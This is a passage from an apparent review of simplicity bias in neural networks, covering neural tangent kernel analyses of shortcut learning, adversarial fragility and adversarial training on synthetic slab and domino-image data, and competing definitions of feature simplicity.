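A third line of theory describes the head start without referring to particular hidden units. Changing the weights to improve the score on one image also changes the scores on other images. The neural tangent kernel measures this influence for every pair of inputs. When two images have a high kernel value, the same weight change moves both scores in the same direction.

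The kernel normally changes during training, but in an infinitely wide network it stays fixed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that such a network can only perform kernel regression, a much simpler procedure whose preferences follow from the kernel at the start. Mathematically, the kernel breaks down into eigenfunctions. Each one is a pattern of scores across the inputs that the network learns independently of the other patterns, and its eigenvalue sets the speed. With squared error as the loss, the remaining error on a pattern with eigenvalue λ after time t is

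remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

If one pattern's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, the network removes 99% of the error on the first pattern in the time it takes to remove about 4.5% of the error on the second.

Pezeshki and colleagues cite several studies showing that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. This may explain why networks learn 5-slabs rather than 7-slabs. A 7-slab alternates between the classes more often over the same range, so it would probably be slower to learn. The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a linear network one by one, while an idealised form of the Muon optimiser learns them all at the same speed.

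In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) used the kernel to analyse how linear networks learn shortcuts from clustered data. Most examples were in clusters defined by the shortcut, and a few were in clusters that contradicted it. Directions that point to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

They also calculated how much each direction matters once training has finished. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

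|w_k| = π_k·m_k / (S + π_k·m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1, one with 45% of the examples and one with 5%. If S is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times as much influence. If S is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The shortcut keeps a large advantage after training only if the examples within each cluster vary considerably.

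Lim and colleagues infer that when spectral decoupling's penalty on the scores becomes very strong, the balance between directions approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the shortcut. In a small experiment with a nonlinear network, a penalty strength of 1.0 was enough to make the two boundaries match. This suggests that limiting the scores weakens the bias without removing its cause, which is consistent with the improvements that Pezeshki and colleagues measured.

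The analysis concerns how common a shortcut is, not how simple it is. Every feature in a linear network is linear, and in the domino images the digit and the photograph are equally common. To connect the theory to more realistic cases, Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labels matched the leading patterns of the kernel in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels matched these patterns more closely than the true labels did. However, the researchers had identified the shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so the result shows an association and does not test whether the theory can forecast which shortcut a network will learn. They also caution that a large eigenvalue does not always mean a large influence after training, because moving a cluster's centre further out can raise the eigenvalue but lower the final weight.

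### Would longer training undo the effect?

None of these proofs covers the deep convolutional networks that ignored the photographs in domino images. Shah and colleagues' theorem, Tsoy and Konstantinov's results and the XOR analysis apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The starvation theorem and the account of learning speeds require linearised networks. The arguments about training time therefore come from simple models, with a few experiments to check them.

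The logistic loss never gives an example a gradient weight of exactly zero, so a network could in principle go on to learn the complex feature, but the signal becomes extremely weak. In a simple model where the score grows in proportion to the accumulated gradient, moving from a signed score of 5 to 10 takes about 144 times as long as moving from 0 to 5.

Longer training does not necessarily help, despite the theory about convergence to a large margin. For nonlinear networks, the margin in this theory differs from the distance between an input and the decision boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layer and still have a small one in the input space. In the XOR-like data of Tsoy and Konstantinov, the solution with four directions is a local optimum for the margin in weight space, so further training brings the network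 closer to it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a ResNet-18 for 256 passes through domino images in which each of the ten digits was paired with one CIFAR-10 category. At intervals, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of the network's last layer to recognise the photographs when the digits no longer matched. The classifier's accuracy measures how well the photographs' categories can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the network relies on that information. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Between passes 64 and 256, it fell by about 8 percentage points when the simple classifier had a mild penalty on large weights.

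Without that penalty there was no fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. The information about the photographs was still there, but the activations related to the digits had apparently grown so much that they masked it.

The network can still learn a more complex feature when some training examples contradict the simple one. An example that the shortcut gets wrong has a negative signed score and keeps a gradient weight above 0.5, so it continues to push the network towards other features. When a constant share of the examples contradicted the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the XOR rule. The network also retained the shortcut, and its hidden units split into one group for each feature.

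## Does ignoring complex features make networks adversarially fragile?

A network that ignores the photographs in domino images is just as accurate on ordinary test images, because the digits alone give the right answer. Shah and colleagues argue that it is less robust, since an attacker only has to disturb the one feature it uses. Their experiments support this for some kinds of attack, but they also produced networks that resisted attack while apparently still ignoring the photographs. Later proofs show that networks can be fragile without ignoring any feature.

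### The margin argument

Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, a rule limiting how much an attacker may change the input. In the margin argument, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates.

Shah and colleagues compare trained networks with an ideal classifier for LMS-5, the dataset with one linear coordinate and many 5-slabs. The ideal classifier averages d simple classifiers, one for each coordinate. To flip its answer, an attacker must change a number of coordinates proportional to d, which takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. If a network uses only the linear coordinate, an attacker can flip its answer with a perturbation whose length doesn't depend on d.

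An idealised calculation shows the scaling. Let each coordinate contribute its distance to the nearest threshold, with a plus sign in the intervals of one class and a minus sign in those of the other, and let the classifier add up the contributions. Every data point is at least 0.1 from the nearest threshold on every coordinate. In the worst case, a positive example is exactly 0.1 away on all of them, so its total is 0.1d. The shortest change that brings this total to zero moves every coordinate by 0.1 and has length

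√(d × 0.1²) = 0.1√d

| Number of coordinates | Margin using all of them | Margin using only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.10 |

The typical length of an input also grows like √d. As d increases, the first classifier's margin therefore stays about the same relative to this length, while the second's shrinks towards zero.

The advantage depends on the threat model. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every coordinate at once, each by up to a fixed amount. Moving all the coordinates by 0.1 then takes a budget of only 0.1, so the worst-placed point can be misclassified at the same budget under both classifiers. Using all the coordinates still helps on average, because few points are this close to a threshold on every coordinate.

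Training does not seem to favor features with larger margins. Shah and colleagues say their theorem about linear-slab-noise data still holds when the classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab coordinate. In that case, the network relies on the simpler linear feature even though it is easier to attack.

### Where the attacks land

Shah and colleagues also computed universal adversarial perturbations, in which an attacker adds the same change to every input. If a network uses only the simplest feature, nearly all of this change should fall on that feature. The share was 99.6% for the linear coordinate in LMS-5, 99.9% for the 5-slab in MS-(5,7), and 99.3% for the digit pixels in the domino images. An evenly spread perturbation would put about 2% on one of 50 coordinates, or half on the digits. On the domino images, the perturbation for DenseNet121 changed a few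 pixels in the digit half and left the photograph essentially unchanged.

These shares follow almost directly from the randomisation results, because an attacker gains nothing by changing inputs that the network ignores. The perturbations add evidence that small changes to the simple feature are enough to ruin performance. On LMS-5, a single shift can move only one class across the threshold, because it moves the other class further away, but that is enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

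On both synthetic datasets, fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs led to essentially the same perturbation. Shah and colleagues take this to explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another, because the same feature is simplest for different architectures.

Relying on one feature also causes the opposite failure, in which the content of an image changes but the network's prediction does not. Earlier researchers had found this failure, and it also occurs with contradictory domino images. A larger margin on the digits would not correct it.

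### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example within a set size limit, and the network trains on the perturbed examples. The usual algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss, bringing it back within the limit whenever it goes over. A network might need the complex features to resist such attacks, so adversarial training could in principle counteract simplicity bias.

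Shah and colleagues tested this on AdvMS-(5,7), a dataset with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab coordinates. They made the gaps wider on the 7-slabs (an effective margin of 0.15, against 0.05 on the 5-slabs), so each complex feature was harder to attack than each simple one. A classifier that used all 20 coordinates could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 0.62, compared with about 0.30 for one that used only the 5-slabs.

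Networks with two layers of 1,000 units reached 100% accuracy under attack for budgets up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs. Randomising the 5-slabs reduced their accuracy to 50%, while randomising the 7-slabs had no effect. Once the budget reached 0.30, training failed and the networks did no better than chance, even when their width was doubled.

Adversarial training therefore made the networks use more features of the same complexity, but not more complex ones. However, below 0.30, the 5-slabs were sufficient, so the training did not require the 7-slabs. Above 0.30, the networks learned nothing useful, so the experiment cannot show which features a successfully trained network would have used.

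For the domino images, the researchers used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.30 per pixel. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 0.999 or higher, while accuracy under attack changed completely:

| Network | Under attack, standard training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.000 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.000 | 0.981 |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 | 0.982 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photographs, based on accuracies of 0.49 to 0.50 in the apparently mislabelled table mentioned earlier. The figures under the same heading for networks with standard training match the main experiments only if the digits were random, so the digits were probably random for the adversarially trained networks too.

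On that reading, the adversarially trained networks could not identify the class without the digits. This is strong evidence that they relied mainly on the digits, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the photographs completely, because a small influence may not show up in accuracy. The missing measurement is accuracy with random photographs after adversarial training.

### Robust while ignoring the photographs

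If Shah and colleagues' reading is correct, the networks with standard training and those with adversarial training all relied on the digits and ignored the photographs. Yet the standard networks failed under almost every attack, while the adversarially trained ones withstood about 98% or more. Ignoring the photographs therefore cannot explain the difference, which must come from how the networks used the digits.

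A network that ignores the photograph may or may not be fragile, depending on how it uses the digit. Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel below 0.5 and a white one above it. A network that compares each pixel with 0.5 could therefore still recover the digit. A network that only adds up the brightness of the digit half's 1,024 pixels would be easy to fool, because an attacker could brighten every black pixel around a 1 by 0.3. That would add about as much brightness as 300 white pixels and bring the total closer to that of a 0.

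The photographs would also have offered little protection at this budget. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, a tenth as large, reduced one network's accuracy from 96% to 41%. Ignoring the photographs may have been a sensible response to the much stronger attack on the domino images. Robust accuracy was already 0.98 or more, so the complex feature could have added at most two percentage points.

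Ignoring features therefore limits a network's robustness but doesn't determine it. On AdvMS-(5,7), no network that used only the 5-slabs could withstand perturbations much above 0.30. In the domino images, the limit set by the digits was higher than the perturbation budget, and networks with standard training fell far below that limit for some other reason.

### Fragile networks that use every feature

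Several proofs show that fragility can arise where no feature is simpler than the rest. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer, trained on points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network exists for such data, with a separate hidden unit for each training example. Flipping its answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d.

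Gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a different kind of network. Its hidden weights are combinations of the training examples, so an attacker can take a small step along every example at once and the effects add up. With m training examples x and labels y of +1 or −1, the perturbation is

z = η · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ)

where η is a small positive number. Subtracting z flips every positive example, and adding it flips every negative one. If the number of examples is proportional to d and they are close enough to orthogonal, z has constant length.

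Training tends towards a large margin in weight space, and Vardi and colleagues also prove that this margin can conflict with robustness. The perturbation z depends only on the training data, so it works on every such network, whatever its width. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks even if the networks don't share a preference for simple features, which makes transfer weaker evidence for Shah and colleagues' explanation.

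The proof holds only for a limited number of training examples and covers attacks only on those examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new examples and to training sets of any size above a minimum, for data that form well-separated clusters. Networks trained on such data classify new examples accurately but remain vulnerable to a single small perturbation.

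Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study what such networks learn from data with k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, where the centre of each cluster counts as a feature. They prove that every hidden unit for the positive class ends up pointing towards the average of all the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class. An attacker can then fool the network by pushing an input against the average, using a perturbation of order √(d/k). A network with a separate unit for each cluster would withstand perturbations of order √d. With ten clusters, the difference is a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

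These networks use every feature but blend them. Each example belongs to only one cluster, so ignoring a feature would cause training errors, unlike in the domino images. Li and colleagues still connect their result to simplicity bias, because the blended classifier has an almost straight decision boundary, while the robust one needs a boundary with many pieces. A preference for simple boundaries can therefore cause fragility even in a network that uses every feature.

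Training with more detailed labels made networks more robust. Li and colleagues proved that the network, when trained to name the cluster instead of the class, learned the features separately and reached the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. They also merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two classes and trained ResNet-18 networks with either the two labels or the original ten. The network trained with ten labels was more accurate under attack on the two-class task.

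Slow training is another possible cause. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at zero. Gradient descent approaches it, but from almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. The distance left after 1,000 steps takes until about step one million to halve, and until about step one trillion to halve again. A network may therefore have a poor margin long after it has classified all its training data correctly, even with no competing features.

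### Features that are fragile in themselves

The idealised margin calculation assumed that all features have equally wide gaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that natural images contain many non-robust features, which predict the label well but which tiny changes can reverse. Using more of them can reduce the margin. For example, if one feature has a margin of 0.1 and another 0.001, a linear classifier that rescales them to count equally has a margin of about 0.002, compared with 0.1 for the first feature alone.

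Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the main evidence. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a network misclassified them, then used the wrong classes as training labels. A new network trained on these seemingly mislabelled images still classified ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that indicate the class in ordinary images too.

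This account describes which features an attacker can exploit, and Shah and colleagues' account describes why a network might rely on those features and ignore sturdier ones, so both can be true. But they differ over the remedy. Training a network to use more features should make it more robust if those features have wide margins, as slabs do, and could make it less robust if they are fragile.

Gorton and Lewis favour superposition as an explanation for adversarial vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has internal dimensions by assigning them directions that are not all at right angles. Changing one property then slightly changes the values the network computes for others, and an attacker can combine many of these small changes. In small networks that compressed 100 properties into 20 hidden units, vulnerability generally rose with the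 amount of superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. In a ResNet-18, the researchers found indirect signs that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they could not change superposition directly to test its effect on robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack from the arrangement of these directions. In small networks, the attacks that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The vulnerability here comes from representing too many properties, which is almost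 the reverse of using only one.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has so many dimensions that every input is close to every class. It predicts that robustness falls as the number of dimensions rises. Ignoring features should add dimensions to this set, since a network that ignores the photographs accepts any picture below a clear digit. But the adversarially trained domino networks suggest that the extra dimensions are not always harmful, because changing the photograph doesn't bring an image closer to the other class.

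### Strengthening the bias in larger networks

Chang and colleagues tested the connection more directly by changing the strength of simplicity bias. They fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions, on CIFAR-10. To strengthen the bias, they used smoother activation functions in two ResNets and smaller scaling factors in the normalisation layers of a vision transformer. They measured the bias by how much more strongly the outputs responded to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail.

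| Network | Ordinary accuracy, weakest to strongest bias | Accuracy under PGD, weakest to strongest bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% → 96.7% | 41.2% → 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9% → 97.0% | 33.9% → 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | 97.7% → 98.0% | 32.5% → 17.3% |

Networks with a stronger bias had slightly better ordinary accuracy and much lower robustness, as Shah and colleagues would expect. However, a small increase in the bias made ResNet-101 slightly more robust, and robustness to an attack that used only the networks' output scores showed no consistent trend. Attacks designed against ResNet-50 transferred slightly better to ResNet-101 when ResNet-50 had a stronger bias, lowering accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average.

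Chang and colleagues did not test whether the networks ignored any predictive feature, so their results concern a preference for smooth functions rather than extreme simplicity bias. Smoother activation functions may also give PGD more useful gradients, which would make the attack stronger and account for part of the ResNets' decline in robustness. The vision transformer kept its activation function and still became less robust, so a stronger attack is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

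## Does "simple" mean linear, shallow or cheap to compute?

Shah and colleagues judge simplicity by the shape of the decision boundary, while Chang and colleagues judge it by how a network responds to coarse and fine detail in images. Other researchers call a rule simple if it has a short description, needs few layers or is easy for a network to extract. These definitions often rank two features the same way, so an experiment can support one definition over another only when their rankings differ.

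MS-(5,7) is the most useful dataset for comparing them. Networks trained on it used the single 5-slab coordinate and ignored all the 7-slabs, so a good definition should rank the 5-slab as simpler. Several measures follow directly from the layout of the intervals:

| Meaning of "simple" | Measure | 5-slab | 7-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few linear pieces | Thresholds needed for perfect accuracy | 4 | 6 |
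| Linearly separable | Whether one threshold is enough | No | No |
| Few input directions | Directions needed | 1 | 1 |
| Low frequency | Length of a full cycle from one class to the other and back | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Shallow | Hidden layers needed | 1 | 1 |
| Few units | Units needed in a single hidden layer | At least 3 | At least 5 |

### Linearity and depth

A feature is linearly separable if a single threshold on it divides the classes. Researchers usually test this by training a linear classifier on that feature alone. A bias toward linearly separable features could explain which feature the networks rely on in LMS-5, but not in MS-(5,7), where no feature is linearly separable.

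A weaker version of the idea is that networks prefer the feature closest to linear. The best single threshold labels about 69% of points correctly on a 5-slab and about 63% on a 7-slab, which matches the networks' preference for the 5-slab. However, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss would find neither threshold, because no slab is linearly correlated with the label. Whether the 5-slab is "more linear" therefore depends on how one fits the linear classifier.

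Depth also explains the result on LMS-5 but not the one on MS-(5,7). A network without a hidden layer can apply only one threshold to a coordinate, so slabs need at least one hidden layer and linear coordinates need none. But one hidden layer is enough for both 5-slabs and 7-slabs. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks with one hidden layer learned 7-slabs when nothing simpler was present, but used only the 5-slab in MS-(5,7), so a difference in required depth can't explain that preference.

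The number of linear pieces does separate the two. In a network with one hidden layer, counting pieces is also almost the same as counting ReLU units. Along a single coordinate, each unit adds at most one bend to the score, so n units give at most n + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross zero only once. A 5-slab needs four crossings and therefore at least three units, while a 7-slab needs six crossings and at least five units.

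Ranking features by their number of pieces matches which ones the networks use, but does not explain why. The networks had at least 100 units, far more than either feature needs, and ordinary training does not penalize using more units. The explanation has to come from how networks learn.

### Few input directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias as a network's output depending on only a few directions in the space of inputs. A direction is a weighted sum of the input numbers, such as the average brightness of an image or the difference between two pixels. This definition doesn't require naming any features in advance.

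Their definition has three conditions:

- There is a projection P that keeps only k directions of the input, where k is much smaller than the total number d.
- If one combines the part of one example that P keeps with the part of another example that P removes, the network's output stays almost the same as for the first example.
- A separate network trained only on the part that P removes reaches high accuracy.

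The second condition is a randomisation test applied to directions instead of coordinates. Directions suit the synthetic data well because Shah and colleagues rotated those data at random before training, so each feature was a direction rather than a single input coordinate. The third condition ensures that the network is ignoring something useful, since ignoring only noise is not a harmful bias.

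In MS-(5,7), the definition correctly describes a network that uses one direction out of 50, but it doesn't predict which one, since a 7-slab also takes only one direction. The definition also ignores how complicated the rule along each direction is, and a single direction could alternate between the classes a thousand times. Morwani and colleagues do prove that, under some technical conditions, very wide networks with one hidden layer end training relying on a linearly separable coordinate alone, so linear separability determines which direction those networks use.

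### Two kinds of frequency

The frequency of a function is how rapidly its output alternates as the input changes. On a 5-slab, the centres of neighbouring intervals are 0.44 apart, so a full cycle from one class to the other and back spans 0.88. On a 7-slab, Shah and colleagues' formula for the widths puts the centres about 0.31 apart, so a full cycle spans about 0.63. A preference for low frequency therefore favours the 5-slab too.

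MS-(5,7) cannot show whether frequency or the number of pieces matters, because every coordinate covers the same range, so a coordinate with more intervals must have them closer together. Doubling the range of the 7-slabs would lengthen their cycle to about 1.26, longer than that of the 5-slab, but they would still need six thresholds. If networks then switched to the 7-slabs, the number of pieces could not be the cause. Frequency might not be the cause either, because larger inputs also produce larger gradients, which could make the stretched feature easier to learn at any frequency.

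Existing results count against a related idea, that networks prefer features on which the score can change gradually. In the dataset for adversarial training, the 7-slabs had wider gaps between intervals than the 5-slabs, so a network using the 7-slabs could have had a less steep score. The network used the 5-slabs instead, which suggests that the number of times the score must change direction matters more than how steeply it must change.

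Chang and colleagues measure a different kind of frequency, that of patterns within an image. Smooth changes in brightness across the whole picture have low frequency, while fine texture and sharp edges have high frequency. They started from a fault in an earlier measure, which gradually blends one image into another and adds up the changes in the network's score along the way.

The earlier measure can rate a function as more complex just because its outputs are larger. For example, a score that swings between −1 and +1 changes by 2 at each threshold, for a total of 8 along a 5-slab and 12 along a 7-slab. Multiplying every score on the 5-slab by ten raises its total to 80 without moving the boundary.

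To avoid this, Chang and colleagues split each image into three bands, with boundaries at 25% and 80% of the maximum frequency. They blend only one band at a time, record how strongly the score responds, and calculate

ratio = sensitivity to the low band / sensitivity to the high band

Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. A higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias. The table shows how it changed in CLIP models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, between the settings meant to give the weakest and the strongest bias:

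| Network | Earlier measure | Ratio of low to high |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 1.59 → 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.57 → 1.34 |
| Vision transformer | 0.28 → 0.32 | 2.64 → 3.31 |

The earlier measure hardly changed in the ResNets and showed no steady trend in any of the three networks. The ratio rose at every step for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, and rose for ResNet-101 apart from one small drop. In ResNet-50, almost all of the change came from sensitivity to the high band, which fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while sensitivity to the low band fell only from 3.28 to 3.22.

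These results show that the ratio can detect subtle differences between large networks, but it does not measure the complexity of the rule a network has learned. Suppose a label depends on average brightness, with the classes alternating over seven intervals from dark to bright. Average brightness is an image's lowest-frequency property, so a network that used it would have a high ratio, even though its rule needs six thresholds. Telling a fine checkerboard from its negative takes only one threshold on a weighted sum of pixels, but the network must respond to high frequencies. The checkerboard is therefore the simpler feature by Shah and colleagues' definition but the more complex one by Chang and colleagues' ratio.

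Chang and colleagues also formally define complexity by the size of a function's highest derivative relative to the others. They cannot compute this for a large model, so they used image frequencies instead. The definition would also be of little help with ReLU networks, because every derivative beyond the first is zero on each straight piece of such a network's score. It therefore could not distinguish a score with four pieces from one with six.

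### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate this length, so researchers use a computable substitute. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) study functions of seven yes-or-no inputs in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint. They write a function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones, then measure how well the string compresses with a method based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which looks for repeated patterns. A string that repeats 01 has low complexity, and a string of coin flips has high complexity.

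The researchers first studied networks without training them. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function, P(f), fell exponentially with its complexity K(f), roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

One additional bit of complexity therefore halves the probability that a random network computes a particular function. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each additional bit, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity. In contrast, nearly all functions picked directly at random are complex.

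A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would not offset the larger number of complex ones. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would together be 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. By their estimate, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, yet most random networks computed complex functions. After training, these networks usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while networks with the ordinary, stronger bias usually settled on functions simpler than the target.

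The researchers then tested whether this initial preference predicted the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With an error of 5% and 64 examples, that is about 4%. They multiplied this probability by the initial preference to forecast how complex the learned functions would be, without reference to gradient descent. The forecast reproduced the main trends across 1,000 trained networks for each target, so much of the bias towards simple functions seems to exist before training.

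In another experiment, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, error grew steadily for a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the data. The ordinary network's error hardly changed, because it seldom learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mingard and colleagues again found that a wider distribution of starting weights made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. But they measured the complexity of random MNIST networks with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely decision boundaries are packed around the data. This measure is closer to counting linear pieces than to measuring the length of a description in bits. They also could not make the simplicity bias much stronger than normal, and in ReLU networks the width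 of the starting distribution barely affected the bias.

These experiments do not test which features a network relies on. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives to the training and test inputs. On ordinary domino images, a network that uses only the digit and a network that uses only the photograph give identical labels, so they count as the same function. They differ only on hybrid images, such as a 0 above a truck. If the inputs included hybrids, a built-in preference for simple functions could still favour the digit rule. An exponential preference could look almost absolute, because a rule ten bits shorter would be about 1,000 times as likely.

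Marty and colleagues give a clearer reason to expect complete reliance on one feature. They treat learning as compression and add up two costs:

total description length = bits for the model + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the labels using the model. It is zero if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1. If a model can do this with the digit alone, including the photograph makes the model longer without reducing the bits needed for the labels. The shortest total description then uses only the digit, however many examples there are. Most of the other definitions can at best rank two features by complexity, and don't imply that a network will ignore the more complex one.

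Marty and colleagues report that this theory also predicts which features networks use when some are more predictive than others. They let a rule's description length depend on the learner, because a learning algorithm may already contain knowledge that makes certain rules short. This is realistic, but it can make the account circular. If we infer that a rule was short for a network because the network used it, the theory can explain any result. A real prediction requires measuring each rule's description length before training the network on data where the features compete.

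A short description does not guarantee that a function is easy to learn. If the classes alternate at even intervals along a coordinate, the pattern has a short description even with 1,000 intervals, because a program needs only the spacing and the number of intervals. Shah and colleagues point out that slabs are special cases of periodic functions, and that earlier researchers had shown that gradient-based methods fail on these when there are many alternations. They used only five and seven slabs because SGD learns those quickly. The theory behind Mingard and colleagues' results allows for such cases because it sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, so complex functions must be rare, but functions with short descriptions can be rare too.

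### What "cheap" could mean

A short program can take a long time to run. For example, a program might start with a whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It then labels the starting number positive if the count of steps is odd. This program fits in a few lines, but it needs 10 steps starting from 26 and 111 starting from 27. A table of a million random labels takes about a million bits to write down but only one lookup to use. Whether a preference for simplicity would favour the program or the table therefore depends on whether "simple" means short to describe or fast to compute.

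Neither preference applies directly to an ordinary feed-forward network, because it carries out the same operations for every input. A network with 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units performs 5,000 multiplications in the hidden layer and 100 for the output, whether it relies on a 5-slab, a 7-slab or nothing at all. An image classifier that ignores the photograph in a domino image still passes all the photograph's pixels through the same filters. Relying on a simple feature therefore saves no running time, and standard training would not reward such a saving anyway.

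"Cheap" must therefore mean something else, possibly low effective depth, where effective depth is the number of successive steps a network needs to compute its answer. Suppose each step can only fold the line of possible values at one point, as taking an absolute value does. The 5-slab is symmetric, so folding it at zero lays its left half over its right half and leaves three intervals. Folding again at the center of the middle interval leaves two, which a single threshold can separate. Each fold can at most double the number of thresholds, so two folds can produce the four that a 5-slab needs, but the six that a 7-slab needs require three folds.

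By this measure, the 5-slab takes less computation in a deep, narrow network. But the networks with one hidden layer showed the same bias, even though they can't carry out a series of folds. Effective depth may contribute to the bias in deeper networks, but the bias can occur without it.

The number of units is a second candidate, but the networks had units to spare.

The remaining sense of "simple" is training effort, the number of updates or examples a network needs to learn a feature. This is close to what other researchers call ease of extraction or availability. They have estimated it, for example, by testing how well a linear classifier can read a feature from an untrained network. Training effort depends on details that the number of pieces leaves out. For instance, doubling the scale of a coordinate enlarges the gradient for its weight but does not change how many thresholds it needs.

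Two of Shah and colleagues' results suggest that training effort matters more than the simplicity of the finished rule. In one, networks were adversarially trained on ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. According to the margins in the paper, withstanding perturbations of size 0.25 takes at least seven of the 5-slabs, while three of the 7-slabs would be enough. The networks used only 5-slabs, which meant at least 28 thresholds along seven directions when 18 thresholds along three directions would have sufficed. They relied on individually simple features even though this made the overall rule more complicated.

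In the other experiment, the researchers took a network that had already learned to use 7-slabs and replaced one of its unused coordinates with a linear one. After further training, the network also relied on the linear coordinate, but it did not completely stop using the slabs, as it would have if training strictly favored the simplest rule. If networks ignore complex features because they are hard to learn, it makes sense that a network can keep using one it has already learned.

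Defining simplicity by training effort can also be circular, since networks learn first what they learn fastest. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how long a network takes to learn each feature on its own, then use those times to predict which feature it will use when both are present. Shah and colleagues report that networks learn both kinds of slab quickly, but they don't compare the times.

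### Why the domino images cannot decide

In the domino images, the digit is simpler than the photograph in almost every sense. A linear classifier separates the digits nearly perfectly but does poorly on the photographs. Separating the digits therefore takes almost no hidden layers and only one direction in the input, while separating the photographs takes a curved boundary, more units and probably a longer description. A convolutional network probably also learns the digits more easily.

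The answer is unclear on only one measure, image frequency. White strokes on a black background have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies. But a 0 and a 1 are still easy to tell apart when blurred, so a network could recognise them from low frequencies alone.

The digits are simpler under nearly all of these definitions, so the networks' choice of them does not favour one definition over another. A more informative test would replace the digit in each domino with a row of 20 black or white squares and make the label depend on whether the number of white squares is odd. That rule has a much shorter description than any rule for telling automobiles from trucks. But it is hard to learn by gradual adjustment, because changing any one square reverses the label and no small group of squares helps predict it. A network that preferred short descriptions would use the squares, while one that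 preferred features that take little training would use the photograph.

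## What happens when the complex feature predicts better?

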